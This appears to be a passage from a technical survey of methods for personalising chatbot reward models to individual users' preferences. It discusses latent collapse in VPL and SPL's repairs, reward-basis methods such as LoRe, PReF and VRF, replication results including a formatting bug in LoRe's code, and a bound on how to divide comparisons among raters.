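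The penalty alone probably doesn't explain this, because it was tiny. Suppose all 1,024 coordinates of z have means of plus or minus 1 and standard deviations of 1. The penalty is then 512, and the middle weight that Kim and Kim tested, 0.000003, reduces it to about 0.0015. Predicting 62% of choices instead of 57% would lower the average loss by roughly 0.02, assuming each model's confidence matches its accuracy. The gain from a working latent would therefore exceed the penalty, but training never finds such a latent. Once the reward model ignores z, the encoder gets no signal about how to improve, and nothing counteracts even a very small penalty.

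*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* provides some support for the second cause. It trains a version of VPL while keeping each user's preference pairs on that user's device. With one of its two language models, whose own scores already strongly favoured one response, the part of the network that reads z received little training signal. The paper's solution was to hide those scores on half the training steps, so that the prediction had to rely on z alone. On UltraFeedback-P with four types, though, a pooled model gets only 57% of choices right, so the text can't determine most of them. The text may just be easier to learn from early in training, before the encoder has learned anything.

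### Swapping every choice

To find out what a working encoder does differently, Kim and Kim swapped the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's preference pairs, creating a fictitious user with exactly opposite choices. They then ran the encoder again and measured how much the mean and log-variance of the latent changed.

They ran this test on Pets, the dataset where two types of user disagree about dogs and cats, using two sizes of the language model Llama 3. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the two means were similar at first, then separated during training until each was roughly the negative of the other, while the variance stayed the same. With the 8-billion-parameter model, neither the mean nor the variance changed, which indicates collapse.

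The mirrored pattern makes sense if the mean records what the user likes and the variance records how informative the answers are. Reversing every answer reverses the taste but leaves the answers about as informative. But an exact mirror image is an idealisation. In the example of the sixty and the forty, let z be +1 for people who like detail and −1 for people who like brevity. Bayes' rule gives a mean of 0.71 after one detailed choice and −0.86 after one brief choice, and the variance differs too, because people who like brevity are more common.

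The swap test does not require knowing each user's type, so developers could run it on real preference data, where nobody knows the types or whether they exist. In the main comparison, however, VPL with the 8-billion-parameter model predicted 75% of choices on Pets, against 61% for the pooled model, and a fully collapsed model could not have had that lead. The collapse and the lead may come from different runs, since Kim and Kim list a penalty weight of 0.0001 for Pets but fixed it at 0.000003 for the comparison.

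### Three repairs

SPL turns the mirrored pattern into a training target. For each user, the program runs the encoder on the original and the swapped pairs and computes a guidance loss,

L_guide = ½ [1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)] + η · ½ [1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)],

where μ is the latent's mean, ℓ is its log-variance, and cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The loss is zero when swapping reverses the mean and leaves the direction of the log-variance unchanged. Kim and Kim set η to 0.1, which makes the mean matter more, and multiplied the whole term by 0.00001 before adding it to the VPL objective.

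The cosine depends only on direction, so an encoder can satisfy the guidance loss with mirrored means that are almost zero. That may explain why the loss often failed to prevent collapse when Kim and Kim added it to VPL without the other repairs.

The next change allows the latent to have a more complicated distribution than VPL's normal one, which has a single peak. If someone's answers fit both a user who cares about honesty and one who cares about truthfulness, a sensible belief about z would have two peaks. SPL therefore draws z₀ from the normal distribution and passes it through two steps of an inverse autoregressive flow, a chain of reversible transformations:

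z_k = m_k(z_(k−1), c_d) + s_k(z_(k−1), c_s) ⊙ z_(k−1).

Here m_k is a shift and s_k is a scale. Neural networks compute both for each coordinate, using only the coordinates before it. This lets the flow produce skewed distributions and link coordinates. The penalty remains easy to compute because each step changes the log-density only by the sum of the logs of the scales.

The flow also takes a vector c from the encoder, and an ordinary flow would feed the whole vector to both networks, which could scramble the mirrored pattern. SPL splits it by running the encoder on the swapped pairs as well:

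c_d = ½ (c − c_swap), c_s = ½ (c + c_swap).

If a coordinate of c is 5 for the real user and 1 for the swapped one, then c_d is 2 and c_s is 3. For the swapped user, c_d becomes −2 and c_s remains 3. The shift uses only c_d, the part that changes sign, and the scale uses only c_s. Kim and Kim prove that the mirroring error has a lower upper bound than with an ordinary flow. This does not show that the error itself is smaller, but accuracy fell by about two points on four types when they substituted an ordinary flow.

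The last repair concerns how the reward model uses z. Where VPL simply joins z to the embedding e of the prompt and response, SPL uses z to rescale and shift the embedding, coordinate by coordinate:

e′ = γ(z) ⊙ e + δ(z).

If the next layer were linear, δ(z) would add the same amount to both responses' scores and cancel out, while γ(z) would weight each feature of the text for that user. According to Kim and Kim, the reward model learns to rely on z when the signal about the user is strong and to fall back on the text when it is weak. The formula has no separate input for uncertainty, so the model would have to infer it from z.

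Kim and Kim tested the parts separately on four user types with the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column shows active units, which are coordinates of the latent whose mean varies between users.

| Parts of SPL in use | Accuracy | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance loss | 57.18% | 0% |
| Conditioning | 56.95% | 0% |
| Flow | 59.10% | 11% |
| Guidance loss and conditioning | 56.87% | 0% |
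| Guidance loss and flow | 62.14% | 94% |
| Flow and conditioning | 62.08% | 93% |
| All three | 62.21% | 96% |

The flow was essential here, but it needed one of the other parts to work well. The guidance loss added only 0.13 points once the other two parts were in place. It mattered much more with the smaller model, where it raised accuracy from 58.5% to 61.6%. Swapping contributes in both cases, because the flow's inputs also depend on it.

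When Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the preference pairs, SPL with the smaller model still reached 61.4%, compared with 58.1% without conditioning. On the same model, SPL took about 2% longer to train than VPL and used 6% more memory.

### Results, and units that are active but useless

Kim and Kim count a coordinate as active if the variance of its mean across the evaluation data exceeds 0.005. If 0% of coordinates are active, the encoder gives essentially the same mean for every user. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback-P, averaged over three runs.

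| Method and penalty weight | Two types: accuracy | Two types: active units | Four types: accuracy | Four types: active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 62.59% | – | 57.40% | – |
| VPL, 0.0000003 | 62.46% | 0% | 57.25% | 0% |
| VPL, 0.000003 | 62.66% | 91% | 57.14% | 0% |
| VPL, 0.00003 | 62.54% | 91% | 57.18% | 0% |
| SPL, 0.0000003 | 63.58% | 92% | 61.92% | 94% |
| SPL, 0.000003 | 63.71% | 97% | 62.21% | 96% |
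| SPL, 0.00003 | 63.43% | 90% | 62.46% | 86% |

With four types, VPL collapsed at every penalty weight and scored no better than the pooled model, while SPL gained about five points. Results were similar for the smaller model. With two types, VPL had no active units at the lightest penalty, but about 91% of its units were active at a penalty a hundred times heavier. If the penalty were the main cause of collapse, collapse should have been least likely at the lightest penalty.

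The two runs with 91% active units are more troubling, because VPL still only matched the pooled model. Its latent varied from user to user without helping to predict their choices. The same thing happened in other runs. When Kim and Kim gave the encoder only two to four pairs per user, VPL had 31% active units but was only about as accurate as the pooled model. On the smaller model, SPL without the guidance loss had 79% active units, close to the full method's 82%, but was three points less accurate than the full method.

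One possible explanation is that the encoder was recording what the pairs were about rather than which responses the user chose. A user whose eight pairs were about cookery would get a different latent from one whose pairs were about history, and every coordinate could be active. Swapping the choices would reveal this, because the mean wouldn't change. The swap test is therefore a better check than counting active units, though accuracy on new choices matters more than either. Nor do many of the latent's 1,024 coordinates need to be active, since two bits of information are enough to distinguish four types.

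### Why the pooled model improved from 50% to 62%

In 2024, Poddar and colleagues reported that, with two user types, their pooled model predicted 50% of choices correctly and VPL predicted 75%. Kim and Kim report about 62% for both models. The two studies' datasets share a name, but their contents appear to differ.

Poddar and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the two types disagreed, which limits any pooled model to about 50% accuracy. Kim and Kim say they chose the winning response by the score that each type cares about, and they mention no such filter. Their sample counts also suggest that they didn't apply one. In the 2024 data, the number of pairs per type rose from about 4,000 with two types to 7,500 with four, because four types are less likely to be unanimous. In the 2026 data, each type contributes exactly 27,818 training samples in both versions, as expected if the other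 types didn't affect which pairs were kept. Poddar and colleagues' released code builds the two datasets with separate commands and different options, so a later team could easily end up with different pairs.

The pooled model's score implies a minimum level of agreement between the two types of user. If both types judged the same pairs, the model matched half the judgements on pairs where they disagreed. For it to reach 62% overall, the types must have agreed on at least a quarter of the pairs, even if it predicted all of those correctly. If it predicted 77% of them correctly, as the 2024 pooled model did for a single type of user, the types would have agreed on about 45% of the pairs.

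Agreement explains why the pooled score rose, but not why VPL lost its lead. An encoder that recognised the two types should still have beaten the pooled model on the disputed pairs. It also had enough information to tell the types apart, since with 45% agreement the chance that all eight of a user's pairs are uninformative is about 1 in 600. The two teams used different language models. Poddar and colleagues also set the penalty weight to zero on this dataset, which removes the pull towards the prior, while Kim and Kim tested only positive weights. It is still unknown whether VPL would collapse on the newer data with its original settings.

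### How much the repair achieves

SPL beats the pooled model by about one point with two user types and by four to five points with four. These gains are hard to judge because Kim and Kim don't compare SPL with a model that is given each user's type. With only two to four pairs per user, the gain on four types shrinks to 1.2 points. This smaller figure may be closer to what a product could achieve, since few real users would want to answer eight questions before a chatbot adapts to them.

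As in VPL's language tests, the simulated users are easier to recognise than people would be. Kim and Kim acknowledge that their method relies on separate, single-turn comparisons, which are burdensome to collect, and they hope to extend it to preferences that people express during a conversation. They give an objective for training a chatbot on SPL's rewards, but their experiments test only how well the rewards predict choices.

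### Rival fixes and replications

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment* addresses the same problem by replacing the standard normal prior with a weighted mixture of other users' latents, whose weights it learns. A second loss pulls each latent towards one of several mutually orthogonal reference vectors. The method also caps the encoder's variance so that the encoder cannot match the prior simply by becoming more uncertain.

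The experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Half the users had only helpfulness comparisons, and the other half had only harmlessness comparisons. Ten users were used in training and another ten only in the test. GPT-4o judged how often each trained chatbot's answers beat those of a fixed baseline.

| | Helpfulness, seen users | Helpfulness, unseen users | Harmlessness, seen users | Harmlessness, unseen users |
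|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pooled methods | 46–47% | 47–48% | 79% | 78–79% |
| VPL without the repair | 56% | 49% | 84% | 75% |
| VPL with the repair | 65% | 63% | 94% | 91% |

The paper infers collapse from plots in which the two groups' latents overlap. But unrepaired VPL beat the pooled methods by about nine points on helpfulness for seen users, which would be unlikely if the latent had no effect. For unseen users, most of that lead disappeared and harmlessness fell below the pooled level. The repair also had an advantage it wouldn't have on real data, because the number of reference points, two, matched the number of groups.

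The reward formula is also a problem because it adds a term that depends only on z to the scores for "first response" and "second response". Read literally, this term can express a preference for a position but not for helpfulness, so the reported gains must depend on something else in the system.

In robotics, *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* cites Kim and Kim and reports that VPL also collapsed in simulated control tasks that were long or had many possible states. The accuracy figures are consistent with this. VPL was slightly worse than a single reward model in five of six environments and 0.4 points better in the other, whereas Poddar and colleagues reported clear successes in their own control tasks. The paper's own method, which gives users weights on shared directions of preference, scored between 78% and 100% with the same information about annotators'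 identities.

A student replication project, *Personalizing RLHF with Variational Preference Learning*, was more favourable to VPL, finding that it significantly outperformed a pooled model at recovering varied reward functions. Its published abstract gives no figures and does not mention collapse. None of these three projects tested SPL, so the evidence for it still comes from the team that designed it.

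## LoRe, PReF and reward features: mixing a shared set of rewards

VPL and SPL both use an encoder to turn a user's choices into numbers, and training can leave that encoder useless. In March and April 2025, three teams proposed methods that don't need an encoder. Barreto and colleagues proposed the reward-feature model. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues proposed PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and Bose and colleagues proposed LoRe (low-rank reward modelling). All three methods score a response as a weighted sum of the functions in a shared reward basis, and only the user weights differ from person to person.

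### From a table of films to a network

The idea comes from collaborative ranking, which recommender systems use to predict one person's tastes with the help of other people's. Imagine a table with a row for each of 1,000 users and a column for each of 10,000 films, where each cell holds the reward a user gets from a film. Ten million cells are far too many to learn from a few comparisons per person. Collaborative ranking assumes that everyone's tastes are mixtures of a few common patterns, and approximates the table P as the product of two much smaller ones:

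P ≈ W R.

With five patterns, W holds five weights per user and R holds five rewards per film, for a total of 55,000 numbers. Everyone's comparisons help estimate R, so the model has to learn only five weights for someone who has compared just a few films.

For a chatbot, an item is a prompt together with a response, and R would need a column for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^450 texts of 100 tokens. Nearly every response that the system will ever have to score is also missing from the training data. Bose and colleagues therefore replace R with a network, R(x, y), that takes any prompt and response and outputs B rewards. User i's reward is then

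r_i(x, y) = w_i · R(x, y),

which means multiplying each of the B rewards by the user's weight for it and adding up the results.

In the LoRe experiments, an existing reward model turns the prompt and response into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, which stays fixed during training, and a matrix with B rows converts the embedding into B basis rewards. With ten basis rewards and 643 users, training fits about 47,000 parameters. VPL's network for the same embeddings has about 2.4 million parameters. Bose and colleagues chose B from values between 2 and 50 by accuracy on held-out data. They also describe more flexible versions that add a small network or fine-tune the underlying language model. Barreto and colleagues trained a whole language model with 2 billion parameters to produce the basis rewards.

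### Fitting the weights

LoRe learns the basis and the weights together by minimising

Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ log(1 + exp(−w_i · [R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)])),

where the first sum runs over users and the second over user i's n_i preference pairs. The square bracket contains B gaps, one for each basis reward. Multiplying them by the weights gives the user's own reward gap, and the rest is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Dividing by n_i makes every user count equally. PReF counts every comparison equally instead, so people who supply more of them have more influence on the basis.

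Suppose the basis has two rewards, one for detail and one for warmth. Answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B on detail and 1 point lower on warmth. For a user with weights (0.8, 0.2), the reward gap is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, which gives an 80% chance of choosing A. For a user with weights (0.2, 0.8), the gap is −0.4 and the chance is 40%.

The basis stays frozen for an unseen user, so the gaps for each of the user's pairs are known and only the B weights have to be learned. This is a logistic regression with a convex loss, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Joint training has no such guarantee, because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown rewards.

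LoRe's weights can't be negative and must sum to one, so if the weight on detail is w, the weight on warmth is 1 − w. When the new user chooses A over B, the model gives this choice a probability of σ(2w − (1 − w)) = σ(3w − 1). This rises with w, so the best fit after one choice is w = 1. The user then chooses D over C, where C leads by 1 on detail and trails by 2 on warmth. The probability of this choice is σ(2 − 3w), which falls as w rises. The two choices together are most probable at w = 0.5.

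PReF and the reward-feature model let the weights take any value, so the same two choices have no best fit, because weights of (2, 2) fit them better than (1, 1), and (4, 4) better still. This is the separation problem that VPL has with perfectly consistent users, and it almost certainly arises whenever a user has answered fewer questions than there are weights. Shenfeld and colleagues prevent it by penalising the sum of the squared weights.

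### Dislikes, scale and the meaning of a weight

LoRe's restriction on the weights prevents it from representing a user who dislikes something in the basis. A user who finds detail tiresome might have weights of (−0.8, 0.2), and would choose answer A only 14% of the time. Even with all the weight on warmth, LoRe would give A a 27% chance, the lowest it can. To describe this user, the basis must also contain a reward for brevity, the opposite of detail.

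In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) created 60 artificial users who often had opposite tastes. With a single basis reward, LoRe predicted 51% of choices, about as well as guessing, while a method with signed weights predicted 89%. LoRe also reached 89% with two basis rewards, since it could then use one as the opposite of the other.

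The restriction also fixes the total size of the weights. Someone with the same tastes as the (0.8, 0.2) user but more consistent choices would need larger weights, such as (1.6, 0.4). LoRe can reproduce the effect of these only if the basis contains stronger versions of the same rewards. But the restriction also keeps the weights from growing without limit when a user has answered only two questions.

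Signed weights are harder to interpret. We can replace the rewards for detail and warmth with their sum and difference. The user with weights (0.8, 0.2) then has weights (0.5, 0.3), and every prediction stays the same. Training does not favour either basis, so a single weight need not correspond to any trait a person would recognise. Shenfeld and colleagues looked instead at the directions along which basis rewards varied most between responses, and asked GPT-4 to describe the responses at either end. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were among the traits they had used to create their simulated users, so the method had found real structure in the data.

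### Ideal points

PAL, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead gives each user an ideal point in a space of possible responses, and the reward falls with the squared distance from that point. The psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced the idea of an ideal point in 1950. It suits preferences for a middle value, such as answers of about 200 words, whereas a reward proportional to length can only favour the longest or the shortest answer.

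This looks like a rival to the reward basis, but the two are closely related. Write f for the position of a response and u for the user's ideal point. Then

−‖f − u‖² = −‖f‖² + 2u · f − ‖u‖².

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels when the model compares two of them. The remaining terms form a weighted sum of shared functions of the response. Each user's weights on the coordinates of f are 2u, while −‖f‖² has the same weight for everyone. If L is length in hundreds of words, the user who wants 200 words has the reward −L² + 4L, which a basis containing L and L² can express. Bose and colleagues note that a second version of PAL, where the ideal point depends on the prompt, is a special case of their formula.

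PAL's first version mixes a few learned prototypes to form each user's ideal point, then passes the result through a neural network, so fitting a new user is no longer a logistic regression.

### From weights to responses

The weighted sum also makes it easier to produce personalised responses. Suppose that a developer has trained one policy for each basis reward, all with the same penalty for departing from the original model. For weights that sum to one, the policy with the highest penalised reward gives each response a probability proportional to

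π₁(y|x)^(w₁) × … × π_B(y|x)^(w_B).

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the detail policy gives one of them 90% of the time while the warmth policy gives it 20% of the time. Under this formula, an even mixture gives that answer 60% of the time. B policies are therefore enough, in principle, for any number of users. But a chatbot produces one token at a time, and mixing the policies token by token only approximates the formula.

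Bose and colleagues explain how to train such policies but tested only whether LoRe predicts choices. A simpler approach is to generate several responses and keep the one with the highest reward for the user. Barreto and colleagues did this with up to 40 responses per prompt. For simulated users, the responses their model picked beat those picked by a pooled reward model, by a margin that grew with the number of responses.

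### Five hundred strangers who count adverbs

Barreto and colleagues also tested how well their model predicts the choices of unseen simulated users. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, including its length, its share of adverbs, its share of vowels and how often it repeats words from the prompt. Each user either likes or dislikes each property, which allows 8,192 different users. In the standard setting, 60 users judged the training pairs from UltraFeedback, and another 500 appeared only in the test.

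The model was not given the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own basis, here with 32 rewards. The table shows how well it predicted the 500 unseen users' choices.

| Pairs from each unseen user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 90 | 79% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 30 pairs, though the figure for 30 pairs is uncertain by about eight points either way. The sudden rise between five and ten pairs is odd, and may be because Barreto and colleagues added the first three rows to an experiment they had already run. Poor accuracy with very few pairs is unsurprising, because a handful of answers fits many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes.

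Several alternatives did much worse with ten pairs. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of 2024, received the user's choices in their prompts but predicted new ones about as accurately as guessing. The test was hard for these models because few people have strong feelings about vowels, and nothing in ordinary text would lead a language model to expect such preferences, whereas the reward-feature model had trained on 60 other users with the same kinds of taste.

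Another alternative was to refit only the last layer of a pooled reward model for each user, but this did no better than the pooled model. Barreto and colleagues conclude that a model trained without regard to who made each choice does not learn the features on which people differ. That is plausible, but the refitted layer also had 1,024 weights to learn from ten pairs, compared with 32 in their own model, so the lack of improvement could also be due to having too little data to fit that many weights.

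The reward-feature model had almost no advantage over VPL. On a version of UltraFeedback with four types of simulated user, all seen in training, it predicted 61.6% of choices correctly, compared with the 61.5% that Poddar and colleagues had reported for VPL.

To get closer to real tastes, Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models as simulated users. They used eight models on UltraFeedback and ten on a second dataset, trained on all but one, and adapted to the held-out one with 50 pairs. Their method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. However, the reward models had learned from many people's judgements, which tends to smooth out individual tastes. The researchers also kept only pairs on which at least three of the models disagreed with the majority.

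### PReF's choice of questions

Shenfeld and colleagues focus on the instability of training the weights and rewards together. They start with a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, where each entry records which response the user chose. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the best approximation of this table by a few shared patterns. This gives them starting values for the user weights and for the reward gaps that the network should produce, and training refines both. When they started from random values instead, accuracy varied much more from run to run, especially for new users.

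The technique works best if many people judge the same pairs, and PRISM's participants seldom did. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o to simulate 1,500 PRISM participants from their survey answers, and collected about 110,000 simulated judgements. Their results on PRISM are based on GPT-4o's predictions of what the participants would like.

PReF also decides what to ask a new user. VPL picks one set of questions for everybody, whereas PReF picks each question in light of the user's earlier answers. Let g be the vector of gaps between two responses, one gap per basis reward. PReF looks for the pair with the largest value of

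√(gᵀ H⁻¹ g), where H = Σ p(1 − p) g gᵀ + βI.

The sum runs over the questions already asked, p is the model's current probability that the user picks the first response, I is the identity matrix and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. H measures how much the answers so far have revealed about each direction of taste. Suppose a user has answered three questions in which the responses differed by 2 on detail and not at all on warmth, p is still one half for all three, and β is 0.1. A fourth question of this kind scores 1.1, while one in which the responses differ by 2 only on warmth scores 6.3, so PReF would ask about warmth next.

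With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. A reward model trained on one user's answers alone needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL and PAL on a smaller dataset they call Attributes. It has 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a taste for formal or humorous answers. A fifth of the users appeared only in the test.

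| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

The paper's text describes these scores as measuring how well each method predicts choices, but the caption calls them win rates over the original model's responses. Either way, VPL is slightly ahead after five answers and stops improving after ten, while PReF keeps improving with more answers.

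### Twenty-eight volunteers

PReF is the only one of the three methods whose designers tested it on people using the personalised system. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mainly in science and engineering. Each volunteer saw two responses to each of 30 prompts and chose the better one, or neither.

PReF selected the first 15 comparisons and used them to fit the volunteer's weights. The other 15 were the test, and the volunteers weren't aware of the switch. Each test pair contained an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a revised version of it. The researchers had GPT-4o revise the answer in many randomly chosen styles, then picked the revision with the highest reward for that volunteer. The basis came from the simulated users in Attributes, so the system had learned nothing from real people before the study.

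The personalised response won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. This is about twice as wide as one would expect from 420 independent comparisons, which suggests that it reflects differences between the volunteers. Some of them preferred the personalised response almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent. (The chart of individual results shows 25 participants, and the paper does not explain what happened to the other three.)

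The study shows that volunteers preferred the system's answers to GPT-4o's, but it can't show that personalisation was the reason. If nearly all of them liked a more engaging style, for example, revising every answer in that style would also have won. The personalised answers had also gone through an extra round of revision. A fairer test would have compared each volunteer's answer with one selected for a different volunteer.

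### LoRe's results and a formatting error

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets. The first, PersonalLLM, contains 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, all scored by ten existing reward models. Each simulated user's preferences are a random mixture of those ten scores. The test used 1,000 seen users with 45 pairs each and 1,000 unseen users with nine pairs each. The second dataset was the Reddit summaries, with 20 seen and 20 unseen workers and 50 pairs from each unseen worker. The third was PRISM, with 643 seen and 643 unseen people and only about four pairs per person.

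The table below shows their results for unseen users next to those from Lee and colleagues, who reran the same methods in 2026. The PersonalLLM columns are for the most varied population, and the Reddit columns are for 150 training pairs per seen worker.

| | PersonalLLM: Bose | PersonalLLM: Lee | Reddit: Bose | Reddit: Lee | PRISM: Bose | PRISM: Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 86.4% | 90.5% | 64.3% | 60.4% | 61.0% | 60.2% |
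| VPL | 86.5% | 86.9% | 62.7% | 56.7% | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 89.3% | 63.8% | 60.6% | 59.0% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 88.6% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 71.0% | 59.7% |

In the original results, LoRe leads on every dataset, and its ten-point lead on PRISM is remarkable given that it used only about four choices from each person. In the later results, the lead shrinks to less than a point on the Reddit summaries and disappears on PRISM and PersonalLLM. The absolute figures aren't directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller language model and had about ten pairs from each unseen PRISM user. But more pairs should have helped LoRe. Its failure on PersonalLLM is especially surprising, because that dataset's users are mixtures with non-negative weights that sum to one, as LoRe assumes.

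Eldagla and colleagues found a likely reason in LoRe's published code, which stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list. The rejected text therefore reached the embedding model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks, and a model could identify the chosen response by its lack of brackets, in the test data as well as in training. When they corrected the format, LoRe's accuracy on new pairs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model it was built on. They report that LoRe's designers, in private correspondence, attributed the difference from the published accuracies to this error.

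It is unclear whether stray brackets explain LoRe's original lead, because the published PRISM figure is 71%, not 98%, and the brackets should have helped the pooled model just as much. But until someone reproduces that lead on clean data, it isn't good evidence that four choices are enough to personalise a reward model.

PReF also did poorly on unseen users when Lee and colleagues ran it on PersonalLLM. It predicted 94.4% of seen users' choices but only 81.1% of unseen users', well below the pooled model. Nine pairs are probably too few to fit its unrestricted weights reliably.

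### Putting a distribution over the user

Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), which Lee and colleagues published in April 2026, combines a reward basis with an encoder that, like VPL's, turns a user's choices into a normal distribution. Each basis reward also has a normal distribution of its own, in the same space and learned during training. The user's weight on a basis reward depends on how close the two distributions are:

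distance² = (‖μ_user − μ_basis‖² + ‖s_user − s_basis‖²) / D,

where μ stands for the means, s for the standard deviations and D for the number of coordinates. The method converts these distances into weights proportional to exp(−distance²/τ), where τ is a constant. If τ is 1 and the squared distances to the detail and warmth rewards are 0.2 and 1.6, the weights come out at 0.8 and 0.2. As with VPL, a new user needs no fitting.

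VRF also moves its predictions closer to 50% when the basis rewards disagree. In the running example, the gaps are 2 and −1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their average is 1.4 and their variance is 1.44. VRF divides the average by √(1 + π × 1.44/8), or about 1.25, which lowers the predicted chance of choosing A from 80% to 75%. The same correction during training reduces the influence of pairs on which the basis rewards disagree.

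A user whose weights are known to be (0.8, 0.2) after a thousand answers gets the same reduction as one for whom those weights are a guess. Uncertainty about the user enters only earlier, through the comparison of standard deviations, so Lee and colleagues are only partly right to describe this as allowing for that uncertainty.

VRF was more accurate than every method it was compared with on all three datasets. For unseen users, it predicted 95.1% of choices on PersonalLLM, 62.4% on the Reddit summaries and 61.6% on PRISM, 1.4 points above the pooled model on PRISM. The probabilities it gave on PRISM were also closer to the true frequencies of people's choices.

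The small gain on PRISM may not come from personalisation. When Lee and colleagues replaced the cautious training loss with the ordinary one, overall accuracy across seen and unseen users fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the pooled model's 60.1%. Giving every user the same weights while keeping the rest of the system unchanged could test this.

### Separating what people share from what they don't

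Eldagla and colleagues ran a test of this kind in November 2026, on a method of their own called Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD). It splits each user's weights into two parts:

w_user = w_shared + δ_user.

Setting δ to zero for everyone leaves an ordinary pooled model, so the change in accuracy measures what personalisation adds. The weights can be negative, and training penalises the size of both parts. LoRe's code has a different option, which pulls the basis towards the scoring direction of an existing reward model. Eldagla and colleagues turned this option off in their comparison because LoRe performed better without it.

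The main data came from Community Alignment, which records choices by 15,000 people in five countries. The experiment used 200 of them, with a median of 225 pairs each. An existing reward model predicted 64% of new choices, RBD 67% and the corrected LoRe 61%. LoRe had fitted 99.5% of its training choices, which suggests that it had largely memorised them. Setting δ to zero changed RBD's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so its whole improvement came from the part that everyone shared. Removing the penalty on δ made no difference, and neither did restricting the test to people with at least 250 pairs.

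Nor did adaptation help 60 people whom the model had not seen in training.

| Pairs from each unseen user | Shared weights only | With the user's own δ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

On PRISM, too, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than another person's. But on the 60 artificial users, a user's own weights beat another user's by about 40 points, so the method can find individual tastes when they are strong. Eldagla and colleagues also altered PRISM's embeddings to give two groups of users opposite preferences. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so PRISM has enough pairs per person to reveal a difference of that size.

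RBD was meant to let each part be interpreted separately, to show which values people share and which divide them. Since real users' δ carried no reproducible information, only the shared part was left to interpret. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with eleven concepts, such as confidence, helpfulness and fluency. It matched seven of them better than chance, but the cosine similarities were all below 0.08. The concept directions also depended on which language model wrote the example texts used to define them. When a different model wrote the examples, the direction for "repetition" roughly reversed.

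Eldagla and colleagues' negative result applies to the embeddings they used, which came from a reward model trained on pooled judgements. If Barreto and colleagues are right that pooled training discards the features on which people differ, no set of weights on those embeddings could recover them. The checks with artificial preferences can't rule this out, because Eldagla and colleagues built those preferences into the embeddings. Training the whole language model together with the user weights, as Barreto and colleagues did, might preserve more of these features, but they have tried it only with simulated users.

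## How many people, and how many comparisons from each

The test on Community Alignment that found no benefit from personalisation used 200 people with a median of 225 preference pairs each. About the same number of pairs could have come from 4,500 people with ten each, or from 45,000 people with one each. In statistical theory, the best way to estimate how well a model works for a whole population is to collect the pairs from as many people as possible. But learning how one person's preferences differ from other people's takes several answers from that person.

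### A bound that favours more people

The case for more people rests on a theorem by Barreto and colleagues. Take a model that predicts users' choices, draw m raters at random from the population, and let each make n comparisons. The training loss is the model's average loss on those comparisons, and the true loss is its average over everyone, including unseen users. Barreto and colleagues cap and rescale the Bradley–Terry loss so that it always lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

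|true loss − training loss| ≤ (1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

Here δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and g is about 3.69. V_within is the variance of the loss across one person's comparisons, averaged over people. V_between is the variance of people's average losses, which is large if the model suits some people much better than others.

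Answers from one person reflect the same tastes, so they aren't independent. The proof therefore uses each rater's average loss over n comparisons as a single observation, with variance V_within/n + V_between. Bernstein's inequality limits the probability that the mean of m such observations differs from its expected value by more than a given error. Setting this limit to δ gives a quadratic equation for the error, and the larger solution is the bound.

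More comparisons per rater therefore shrink only V_within. Suppose both variances are 0.05. A hundred raters with ten comparisons each give a bound of about 0.077, and unlimited comparisons from the same raters lower it only to 0.074. A thousand raters with one comparison each give 0.028. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a newly drawn rater. This ignores the cost of recruiting raters, which may be much higher than the cost of asking one more question.

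The bound is more useful for dividing a budget than for predicting accuracy. If the cap corresponds to a predicted probability of 1%, a rescaled loss of 0.077 is about 0.35 on the ordinary scale, about half the loss of a model that gives every choice a 50% chance. But in Barreto and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, accuracy on 500 unseen users did rise with the number of training raters, which fits the bound's general pattern.

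### Why one comparison each is not enough

The bound applies to any model chosen before the data come in, including a pooled one. One comparison from each of a thousand people would give a precise estimate of a pooled model's loss, but would not make the model any better at telling those people apart.

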